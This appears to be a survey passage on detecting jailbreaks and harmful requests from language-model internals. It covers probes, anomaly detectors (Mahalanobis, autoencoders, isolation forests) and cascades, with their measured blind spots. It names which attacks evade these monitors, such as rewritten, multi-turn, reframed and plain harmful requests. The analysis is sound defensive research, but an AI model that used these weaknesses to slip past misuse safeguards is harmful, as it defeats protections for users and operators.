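The Gemini probes read only the prompt, using the hidden states of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are hard to detect because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes mostly on short prompts, with some multi-turn conversations, and tested them on prompts that differed from the training data. These included traffic from another Google product, long prompts padded with program code, conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and requests that another model had rewritten to disguise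 them.

Older types of probe had the most trouble with long prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens works on short prompts, but in a long prompt the harmless tokens can outweigh a harmful passage. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and all others each score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost −1.

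Taking the highest token score in the prompt avoids the dilution but causes false alarms. If one benign token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 900,000 benign tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

Kramár and colleagues' Max of Rolling Means attention probe is a compromise between the two. It works in four steps:

1. A small neural network processes each token's hidden state.
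2. From the result, the probe computes a value v(j), which measures how harmful token j looks, and an attention weight a(j), which measures how much the token should count.
3. For every window of ten neighbouring tokens, it computes the weighted average Σ a(j) v(j) / Σ a(j).
4. It takes the highest average over all windows.

For example, if the three tokens in a window have values 4, −1 and −1 and weights 8, 1 and 1, their weighted average is 3, while their plain average is 0.67. The weights let one informative token dominate the average, but text outside the window has no effect on it. The real probe has ten heads, each of which computes its own values and weights and can learn to detect something different.

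The table compares this probe with three older types and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues prompted to judge the same requests as text.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn conversations flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% | 70% | 48% |
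| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 75% | 3% | 14% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3% | 2% | 43% |
| Max of Rolling Means attention | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% | 9% | 21% |

The new probe largely solved the problem of length without training on long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. The benign conversations in the table were about cybersecurity and were meant to resemble attacks. The percentages fit a set of only 61 conversations, so the new probe's 11% is seven conversations.

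The new probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten set "adaptive red teaming", but the final version used a single rewrite of each request, with no feedback from the detector. They had also tried a more elaborate method with feedback, but found it not significantly better. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

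They also claim better performance than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. The cost claim is plausible and fits Anthropic's estimate, but the performance claim is too strong for the probe they selected. Their combined error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe scored 2.64% on this measure, worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) but better than the smaller Flash-Lite (3.71%).

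A cascade that combined the probe with a language model did better than either method alone. The probe allowed prompts that scored below a low threshold, flagged those above a high one, and sent only the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash brought the error below that of Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the options.

Kramár and colleagues trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Choosing the best starting point typically reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the 3.9-point difference between typical runs of the best and the simplest design. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. The best probe it found had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different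 from theirs. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work.

### A few examples from the operator's own traffic

Developers often have to train a probe on artificial data because they don't yet have examples from the service it will protect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance is lost this way and how few real examples are needed to recover it. Their probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical problems. This target is broader than jailbreaks and includes many legitimate requests, but the problem of moving from artificial to real data is the same.

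McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a 1% FPR, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset clearly improved the probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to act as a judge. The GPT-4o conversations still helped when 256 real examples were available. The researchers didn't give the language-model classifiers the same extra examples, which may partly explain the probes' lead.

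The cascade sent the cases with the least certain probe scores to a language model, then averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that checked 40% of cases performed as well as when it checked all of them. Overall, the cascades gave equal performance with a half to a third of the compute, though none beat the strongest language model alone.

These savings are much smaller than Anthropic's, partly because of how the cascade chose which conversations to send to the expensive model. It sent those with scores closest to the median, which makes sense in a test set where half the conversations are high-stakes. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so the median score there belongs to an ordinary request, and the same rule would send harmless prompts to the expensive model. An operator would need a rule based on high scores, like Anthropic's.

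McKenzie and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the Max of Rolling Means probe, without attention weights, and found it worse than probes that average over the whole conversation. This is consistent with the Gemini result, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its full context, while one harmful request in a long file of code may take up a single line. A designer therefore has to know where in the text the evidence is likely to be before choosing how to combine the tokens.

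### What the 2026 system cards state

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, states that a probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic for harmful cyber use. The probe passes anything it flags to a trained language-model classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained these classifiers on forbidden cyber exchanges and attacks from automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long autonomous tasks. *Section 3*, an outsider's summary of the cyber chapter in the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions probe classifiers that monitor misuse.

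The Opus 5 card describes two ways to limit the harm from false alarms without improving the probe. Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers need in order to fix their own software, but still blocks them in compiled programs. It also lets security professionals apply for an exemption from some of the blocks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers will still block some benign or borderline requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. The card's summary reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more frequent blocks than on Opus 5, without giving figures for either comparison.

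## Anomaly detectors fitted to benign prompts

The probes that protect Claude and Gemini learned from examples of misuse, which their developers had to write or collect. An anomaly detector is meant to learn from benign prompts alone, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen.

This approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that benign prompts fill a compact region of the feature space whose shape can be learned from a moderate number of examples. Otherwise, new kinds of benign prompts fall outside the learned region and cause false alarms. The second is that attacks fall outside the region. Attacks that fall inside it go undetected.

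In the earlier two-dimensional example, the detector measured a prompt's distance from the centre of a circle. Real features vary by different amounts and often vary together, so designers need other ways to measure how unusual a prompt is. The detectors below use Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction error or an isolation forest.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt is from the benign average, relative to how much benign prompts usually vary in that direction. Let μ be the average feature vector of the benign prompts and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The distance is:

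D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose two features measured on benign prompts each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second point is much more unusual because benign prompts with a high value on one feature usually have a high value on the other.

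The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For hidden states with 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 200 prompts has no inverse. One solution is to ignore the correlations and divide each feature by its standard deviation. Another is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ) Σ + λ v I

Here v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and λ is between 0 and 1. A larger λ moves the covariance estimate closer to that of independent features with equal variance.

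Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use both solutions. Their detector, LCF, needs only 200 clean prompts. It reads the change that each layer makes to the last token's hidden state, δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ), and computes the score in three steps:

1. At each layer, subtract the benign average from δ(ℓ), divide every entry by its benign standard deviation, and take the length of the resulting vector.
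2. Standardise these lengths so that all layers are on the same scale.
3. Combine the layers with a Mahalanobis distance, using shrinkage.

The third step uses only one feature per layer, or 28 to 48 features in the models tested, so 200 prompts are enough to estimate how the layers vary together.

The first step gives most weight to entries that hardly vary among benign prompts. If two entries have benign standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 and both shift by 1, they contribute 0.5 and 10 before squaring. Min and colleagues expect attacks to show up mainly in these low-variance entries.

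Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, a supervised detector. LLMScan skips each layer in turn and records how the model's output scores change. It also replaces individual tokens and records how the attention changes. A small neural network trained on labelled examples then uses these changes to separate attacks from clean prompts. Min and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of model and attack, using the same collection of prompts as for LCF. The table gives the AUROC of LCF first and LLMScan second. DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI without rules, while the role-play prompts take a softer approach and present the request as a creative exercise.

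| Model | GCG | DAN | Role-play | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.927 / 1.000 | 0.896 / 1.000 | 0.647 / 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.912 / 0.994 | 0.955 / 1.000 | 0.968 / 1.000 | 0.805 / 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.976 / 0.991 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.923 / 1.000 | 0.842 / 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.972 / 1.000 | 0.988 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.937 / 0.981 |

The gap is widest on plain harmful requests, at 0.34 on Llama 3. These requests have no odd suffix or template, so they resemble ordinary questions in form. On Llama 3, LCF flagged only 27% of them and also flagged 13% of clean prompts. The second assumption holds much better for prompts that look strange than for harmful prompts in general. This weakness matters less in practice because an aligned model usually refuses plain harmful requests without a detector.

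LLMScan's results are close to a best case because it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. The test sets were also small. With 30% of the 50 DAN prompts held out, a perfect score on DAN means that about 15 attacks all scored above the clean prompts. LLMScan runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took about 5 to 25 seconds, whereas LCF uses the single run that the model needs anyway. The two detectors also read different features, so labels may not explain the whole gap.

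Min and colleagues note that the average gap shrinks from 0.16 on Llama 3 to 0.03 on the largest model, and suggest that model size is the reason. But only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Reconstruction error

If an autoencoder rebuilds a feature vector x as x̂, the reconstruction error is the squared length of the difference:

e(x) = ‖x̂ − x‖²

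Suppose a detector uses three features, each a classifier's estimate at one layer of how likely the prompt is to be harmful. Suppose also that the three estimates are always nearly equal for benign prompts. An autoencoder that can store only one number may then learn to store their average and output it for all three.

| Prompt | Features | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.007 |
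| Jailbreak prompt | 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Plain harmful request | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

The jailbreak prompt stands out because its values differ between layers. The plain harmful request fits the benign pattern of equal values, so it gets a perfect score even though no benign prompt has values this high. A real autoencoder might reconstruct the request badly because it wasn't trained on such high values, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

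JailDAM applies an autoencoder to CLIP embeddings, while Learning to Detect applies one to layer-by-layer probabilities much like those in the example. For the latter, Liang and colleagues trained the layer classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and plain unsafe inputs and kept the layers with at least 90% accuracy on separate validation pairs. They then trained the autoencoder on the classifiers' outputs for 320 safe inputs. Fitting everything took about 14 seconds.

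Although the classifiers were not trained on jailbreaks, on average they gave jailbreak prompts higher probabilities than safe inputs and lower ones than plain unsafe inputs. At individual layers, the values for jailbreak and safe inputs overlapped. Liang and colleagues measured this overlap as the range between the lowest jailbreak value and the highest safe value, and it averaged more than 40% on all three models. Because of this overlap, separate thresholds for each layer did worse than the autoencoder, which can use the combination of values.

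With an average AUROC of at least 0.971 on every model, Learning to Detect beat the older detectors on all but one of the six attacks. On MML, GradSafe had the higher AUROC on all three models:

| Model | Learning to Detect on MML | GradSafe on MML |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| CogVLM | 0.880 | 1.000 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that MML prompts follow a distinct distribution that gradients capture better. They don't test this, but the result shows that an attack can be clearly detectable in the gradients and less so in the layer classifiers' outputs.

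The test is stricter than many in that the safe training inputs came from GQA, a set of questions about images, while the safe test inputs came from another dataset, MM-Vet v2. The benign region learned from GQA therefore also worked on MM-Vet v2. But MM-Vet v2 was the only source of safe test inputs, and Liang and colleagues set their thresholds on other items from it, so the test doesn't show how well the thresholds would work on a third kind of input.

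FrameShield combines the ideas behind Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (*Hiding in Plain Text*, 2026) designed it for attacks that keep a harmful goal and change only its presentation, such as by writing a request as a scene from a film script. They first train a small network to split a hidden state into goal features and framing features, using pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings and pairs with the same framing but different goals.

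FrameShield then models the framing features of about 1,200 benign prompts. It rotates the features into uncorrelated directions, ordered from most to least variable, and divides each by its standard deviation, a step called whitening. It discards the first r directions, which together account for 80% of the benign variance, and adds up the squares of the rest:

s(x) = z²(r+1) + … + z²(d)

Here z(i) is the whitened value in direction i, and d is the number of directions. Summing over every direction would give the squared Mahalanobis distance. Leaving out the directions in which benign prompts vary most gives a score similar to a reconstruction error, because it measures only what those directions can't reproduce.

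Suppose there are three directions with variances of 6, 2.5 and 1.5. The first two account for 85% of the total, so only the third counts toward the score. A prompt four standard deviations from the average in the third direction scores 16, while one equally unusual only in the first direction scores 0. The detector therefore misses prompts that are unusual only in the directions where benign prompts vary most.

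The features only partly separate a request's goal from its framing. Farzam and colleagues found that on Llama 3, framing explained 0.22 of the variation in the framing features, and the goal explained 0.18. The detector may therefore react to a request's goal as well as its framing.

They compared FrameShield with JBShield on eight models. JBShield is an earlier hidden-state detector that, according to Zhang and colleagues, needs jailbreak prompts for calibration. The basic version of FrameShield, which reads the last layer, was more accurate than JBShield on seven models, with accuracies between 58% and 82%. A second version reads the layer that best separates benign from harmful prompts. It was more accurate than JBShield on all eight, with accuracies between 74% and 94%, but choosing the layer requires harmful examples.

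The lowest result, on Llama 2, suggests a serious problem with false alarms. An accuracy of 58% and an F1 score of 0.70 imply that about 49% of all test prompts were attacks that the detector caught, and only about 9% were benign prompts that it let through. If half the test prompts were benign, the detector flagged roughly four in five of the benign ones. Farzam and colleagues had set the threshold at the 95th percentile, which should flag one in twenty benign prompts.

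On Llama 3, a second comparison gives FrameShield an accuracy of 96% and GradSafe 37%. These results are hard to compare because the two detectors were apparently not tested on the same mix of prompts. GradSafe's accuracy and F1 score are consistent with a test set made up entirely of attacks, where accuracy equals the TPR. On such a set, FrameShield's accuracy of 96% would give an F1 score of 0.98, but its reported score is 0.86.

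### Isolation forests

An isolation forest doesn't measure distance from an average. It cuts the feature space at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a prompt from the benign examples. Each tree in the forest grows as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of benign prompts.
2. Choose one feature at random, then a random cut-off between the sample's lowest and highest values for it.
3. Divide the sample at the cut-off.
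4. Repeat the last two steps on each part until every prompt is alone. (In practice, trees stop earlier and estimate the remaining number of cuts.)

Unusual prompts need fewer cuts. If five prompts have values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first random cut falls between 4 and 20 in 84% of cases and isolates the last prompt at once. The forest averages the number of cuts over all trees and converts it into a score:

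s(x) = 2^(−average number of cuts / c)

The constant c is the average number of cuts for a random sample of a given size, about 11.6 for 512 prompts. A prompt that needs 11.6 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs five scores 0.74.

This method needs no covariance matrix and can learn irregularly shaped regions. However, all the cut-offs lie within the range of the benign sample. In the example above, a new prompt with a value of 500 would follow the same path through the tree as one with a value of 20. The forest can flag a value as extreme but doesn't measure how far it lies beyond the benign range.

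Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) gives the forest one feature per layer. At each layer, Zhang and colleagues sort the stored anchors by their distance from the new prompt's hidden state, find the nearest benign anchors and average their positions in the list. They use the ten nearest, but two are enough to show how it works. In this invented example, B is a benign anchor and H a harmful one, from nearest to furthest:

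| Prompt | Layer | Order of the anchors | Positions of the two nearest benign anchors | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | 5 | B, B, H, B, H, H | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Benign prompt | 18 | B, B, B, H, H, H | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Benign prompt | 30 | B, H, B, B, H, H | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 5 | H, B, H, B, B, H | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 18 | H, H, H, B, B, H | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
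| Jailbreak prompt | 30 | B, H, B, B, H, H | 1 and 3 | 2 |

The benign prompt becomes the list (1.5, 1.5, 2) and the jailbreak prompt (3, 4.5, 2). A detector that read only layer 30 couldn't tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real jailbreak prompts, which resemble harmful requests in some layers and become more like benign prompts in the deeper ones, which prepare the model's answer. They argue that this pattern is more stable than the hidden states themselves, and that an attacker can't optimise against a ranking directly.

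The full detector has 500 trees. With ten neighbours and 800 anchors of each kind, each feature can range from 5.5 (if the ten nearest anchors are all benign) to 805.5 (if every harmful anchor is closer than any benign one).

The average AUROC across the ten attack families was above 0.92 on every model. None of the attacks were adapted to the detector. The last column gives the highest average AUROC among the older internal-signal detectors in the same comparison.

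| Model | MTK, average | MTK, worst attack | Best older detector, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.813 (GradSafe) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.632 (GradSafe) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.808 (HSF) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.895 (HiddenDetect) |

MTK's worst-attack scores are more impressive than its averages. The older detectors all scored below 0.5 on some attacks, while MTK's lowest score in forty tests was 0.835, against SAA on Vicuna. That was also one of the few tests where an older detector scored clearly higher than MTK, with HSF reaching 0.976.

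The forest contributes to these results, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors work consistently well with their features. On three attacks against Llama 2, the forest averaged 0.938, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a smooth boundary around the benign examples) 0.878, and a method based on principal components 0.814. Layers from the deeper half of the network worked better than those from the shallower half, and using all layers worked best. Performance also depends on which prompts serve as anchors.

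Zhang and colleagues write that the anchors and the test prompts come from different datasets, but the datasets they list for each overlap. Some harmful anchors come from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests behind the test attacks. OR-Bench supplied 200 of the benign anchors as well as the pseudo-malicious test prompts. The anchors and the test set may not share any prompts, but the test is still easier than one with entirely new sources.

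### Unfamiliar harmless prompts

The main objection to anomaly detectors trained only on benign data is that they may mistake an unfamiliar prompt for a malicious one. A chat service receives recipes, legal questions, computer code and poems in many languages, and no small sample covers them all. Hua and colleagues raised this objection and tested it on JailDAM.

They first showed that the usual test is easy. Following JailDAM's procedure, they fitted a detector to 414 benign examples from MM-Vet v2 and tested it on the rest of that dataset and three collections of attacks. A plain Mahalanobis distance on one middle layer of LLaVA reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. With embeddings from FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model, it still reached 0.977. FLAVA's embeddings contain nothing about how LLaVA reacts to a prompt, so most of the detector's success must come from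 general differences between the datasets, such as topic and format.

Next, they added harmless inputs from other fields to JailDAM's test, including questions about medical images.

| Test | AUROC | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs from the familiar dataset | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Unfamiliar benign inputs added | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged many of the new benign inputs. Precision would fall somewhat in any test with more benign inputs, but AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of the two classes, so its drop is the better evidence.

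A comparison by Zhang and colleagues also casts doubt on JailDAM's original results. JailDAM averaged only 0.627 on LLaVA and 0.593 on Qwen-VL, although two of the three attack collections were the same as in the easy test. A difference between the benign training and test data would explain the lower scores, but so would other differences in the set-up.

JailDAM reads CLIP embeddings, but LCF provides some evidence that these results also apply to detectors that read hidden states. Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions doesn't carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code, so an operator needs 200 clean prompts from each setting. Even with suitable prompts, LCF's FPR in the jailbreak tests was between 13% and 22%, above the target of 10%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of 200. But the rate exceeded the target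 on all four models, so part of the cause may be that the detector fits its calibration prompts better than new ones.

Learning to Detect and MTK are harder to fit into this picture, because both did well on benign prompts from sources that hadn't supplied all of their benign examples. A likely reason is that harmful prompts had already shaped their features:

| Detector | Benign data | Use of harmful prompts |
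|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 414 examples in the easy test | None |
| LCF | 200 prompts | None |
| Learning to Detect | 320 inputs for the autoencoder, 100 for the classifiers | 100 inputs to train the classifiers |
| MTK | 800 anchors | 800 anchors |
| FrameShield | About 1,200 prompts | Training of the feature network; choice of layer in one version |

A question about an X-ray may be far from every benign anchor, but its rank in MTK stays low if the harmful anchors are even further away. The layer classifiers in Learning to Detect may also give the question a low probability of harm, because it doesn't resemble the harmful requests they were trained on. Both detectors therefore measure something closer to harmfulness than to novelty. No one has tested this explanation by removing the harmful data and repeating the tests on unfamiliar benign prompts.

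### Scoring against both classes

Hua and colleagues propose measuring the distance to known malicious prompts as well. Their Representational Contrastive Scoring comes in two versions. The first treats each training dataset as a separate group with its own average and covariance matrix, and subtracts one Mahalanobis distance from another:

s(x) = distance to the nearest benign group − distance to the nearest malicious group

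The second version scores a prompt by its distance to the 50th-nearest benign example minus its distance to the 50th-nearest malicious one, and needs no covariance matrix. In both versions, a high score means the prompt is closer to the malicious data.

The detector reads the hidden state at a layer chosen using pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with almost the same wording, such as one about sniping bargains in an online shop and one about sniping a person. A network trained to push the benign and malicious averages apart then reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers. Without this step, the detector performs noticeably worse.

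The test data mixed text with images and included an attack type that was not in the training data. At the best layer, the Mahalanobis version averaged an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA and 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.789 for JailDAM. It added at most 5.5% to the time the model takes to process a prompt.

The improvement in false alarms is less clear. At Hua and colleagues' thresholds, the two versions flagged between 10% and 25% of benign inputs on average, depending on the model and layer. HiddenDetect flagged 17% on LLaVA, though it caught fewer attacks. When Hua and colleagues gave JailDAM a second autoencoder for malicious inputs, its TPR rose from 71% to 93%, while its FPR fell only from 27% to 24%. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms further but lost some of the extra detections. They suggest that, because the AUROC is so high, an operator could keep the FPR below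 1% and still catch most attacks, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

The remedy also gives up some protection against new attacks. Suppose an unfamiliar prompt is 10 units from the nearest benign group and 14 from the nearest malicious one. Its score is 10 − 14 = −4, so it passes, whether it is harmless or a new kind of attack. A benign-only detector with a threshold of, say, 6 would flag it in either case. The remedy therefore avoids a false alarm if the prompt is harmless but misses the attack if it is not. The multi-turn jailbreaks that Hua and colleagues' detector missed until they added examples to its training data may have been attacks of this kind.

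An operator also has to collect malicious prompts and keep the collection up to date, which anomaly detectors were supposed to make unnecessary. Training is also less predictable. Over 20 runs from different random starting points, the nearest-neighbour version had an average false-positive rate of 10% at its best layer on LLaVA, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to the network's size relative to its small training set, and expect more data to help. Unless the variation is reduced, an operator would have to measure the false-positive rate again after every retraining.

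## Does the signal follow intent or wording?

All three kinds of detector rely on the argument that the model's internal signals represent what the user wants, so a detector that reads those signals follows intent regardless of wording.

Some evidence supports the first step. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model refuses a harmless prompt by mistake, its internal state at the end of the user's text still resembles its state for other harmless prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three open models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time.

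The second step is weaker because the same signals also contain the prompt's vocabulary and phrasing, and a detector that picks up only those can do well on many test sets. Pseudo-malicious prompts make a good test because their wording sounds harmful but their intent is harmless.

### What a word counter can do

A classifier that uses only the prompt's text shows how well jailbreaks can be detected from wording alone. A common choice is TF-IDF with logistic regression. It represents a prompt by its word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and learns one coefficient per word. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection.

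Wang and colleagues tried an even simpler method, naive Bayes on counts of words and short word sequences. It was 84% to 100% accurate on splits where their probes exceeded 98%. On data this easy to classify, a high score is weak evidence that a probe detects intent. The models' good answers to direct questions are also weak evidence that they recognize intent, because those prompts came from the same collections.

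Still, a probe can perform as well as a word counter without working the same way. To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On AdvBench, probes for three models still flagged 74% to 79% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged 0.2% to 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of AdvBench requests more than their content. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

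Phrasing can also mislead a probe in the other direction. One probe for Gemma-3-27B, trained on ordinary Alpaca instructions and a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, flagged 10% of the ordinary instructions in another dataset, Dolly, and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because a probe that ranked harmful requests above benign ones would flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold. The probe may have learned to tell questions from commands, since Alpaca consists largely of commands.

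### Training on matched wording

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest. Its safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, so a probe gains little from the words themselves. The probes were logistic regressions on the average hidden state of the last eight tokens in four base models, and Tsatsos always tested them on types of prompt absent from the training data.

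He then tested the probes on OR-Bench without further training. The harmless prompts came from its hard subset and the harmful ones from its collection of toxic prompts. The last two columns show what each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated probability of 50%.

| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts flagged |
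|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 81% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The XSTest results show that hidden states contain useful information beyond the wording, and that a simple probe can learn to find it if the training data favor doing so. This also explains why Wang and colleagues' probes did so badly on XSTest, since their training data let them succeed by relying on vocabulary and phrasing.

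On OR-Bench, the probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20, and only the probe for the largest model kept its full lead. Testing against ordinary instructions would have hidden this problem, because with Alpaca prompts as the benign set, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944 and flagged at most 3% of those prompts.

Some of the false alarms may be labelling errors. *OR-Bench* used the open model Mixtral to invent harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that still sounded harmful. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. Compared with expert labels, the vote wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. *OR-Bench* calculates that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those kept would be harmful. That is about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts in the full benchmark.

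The hard subset has only 1,319 prompts, chosen because several leading models refused them. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so harmful prompts mislabelled as safe are likely to be more common in this subset. But around a third of the subset would have to be harmful for labelling errors to account for all of the false alarms.

### Moving a probe to a related model

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base model. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training it on outputs curated with its larger R1 model. In both, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

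Geometry explains much of this. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe still measures cos θ of the distance between their centres. At 35°, that is 82%. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. Keeping 82% of the separation would reduce this to about 0.89, close to the old probe's actual score of 0.897.

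Tsatsos also measured 38 other directions in the distilled models, based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts.

An operator who replaces a model with a close relative may be able to keep the probe but not its threshold. On the distilled models, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. A stable AUROC also doesn't show that a probe tracks intent, because the AUROC could be just as stable if the probe tracked how dangerous a prompt sounds. Tsatsos tested only linear probes and entered the prompts as raw text, without the markers that chat software adds.

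### Intent, text or refusal

A signal that follows intent should also be separate from the model's decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 chat models. They reworded harmful and harmless requests, gave them persuasive framings or jailbreak-style wrappers, and made some harmless ones sound alarming. They compared 38 ways of reading the hidden states with text-only classifiers trained on the same examples, and with the models' refusals.

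Harm and refusal usually go together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a score measures. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. Let π(A) be the probability that A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. Their statistic is:

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

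If the two models' detectors give each prompt the same score as each other, Π is zero, because any gain in predicting A's refusals is matched by an equal loss in predicting B's (for example, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B). Π is positive if each detector's scores follow its own model's refusals. For comparison, using the probability that the model's reply opens with a refusal as the score gives a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

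At the last token of the user's text, the scores were largely independent of each model's refusals, in line with Zhao and colleagues' findings. But on all 15 models, their detector, Latent Guard, ranked harmful prompts less accurately than TF-IDF. Trained probes did about as well as classifiers that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors a separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. An operator could run such a classifier without access to the protected model's internals.

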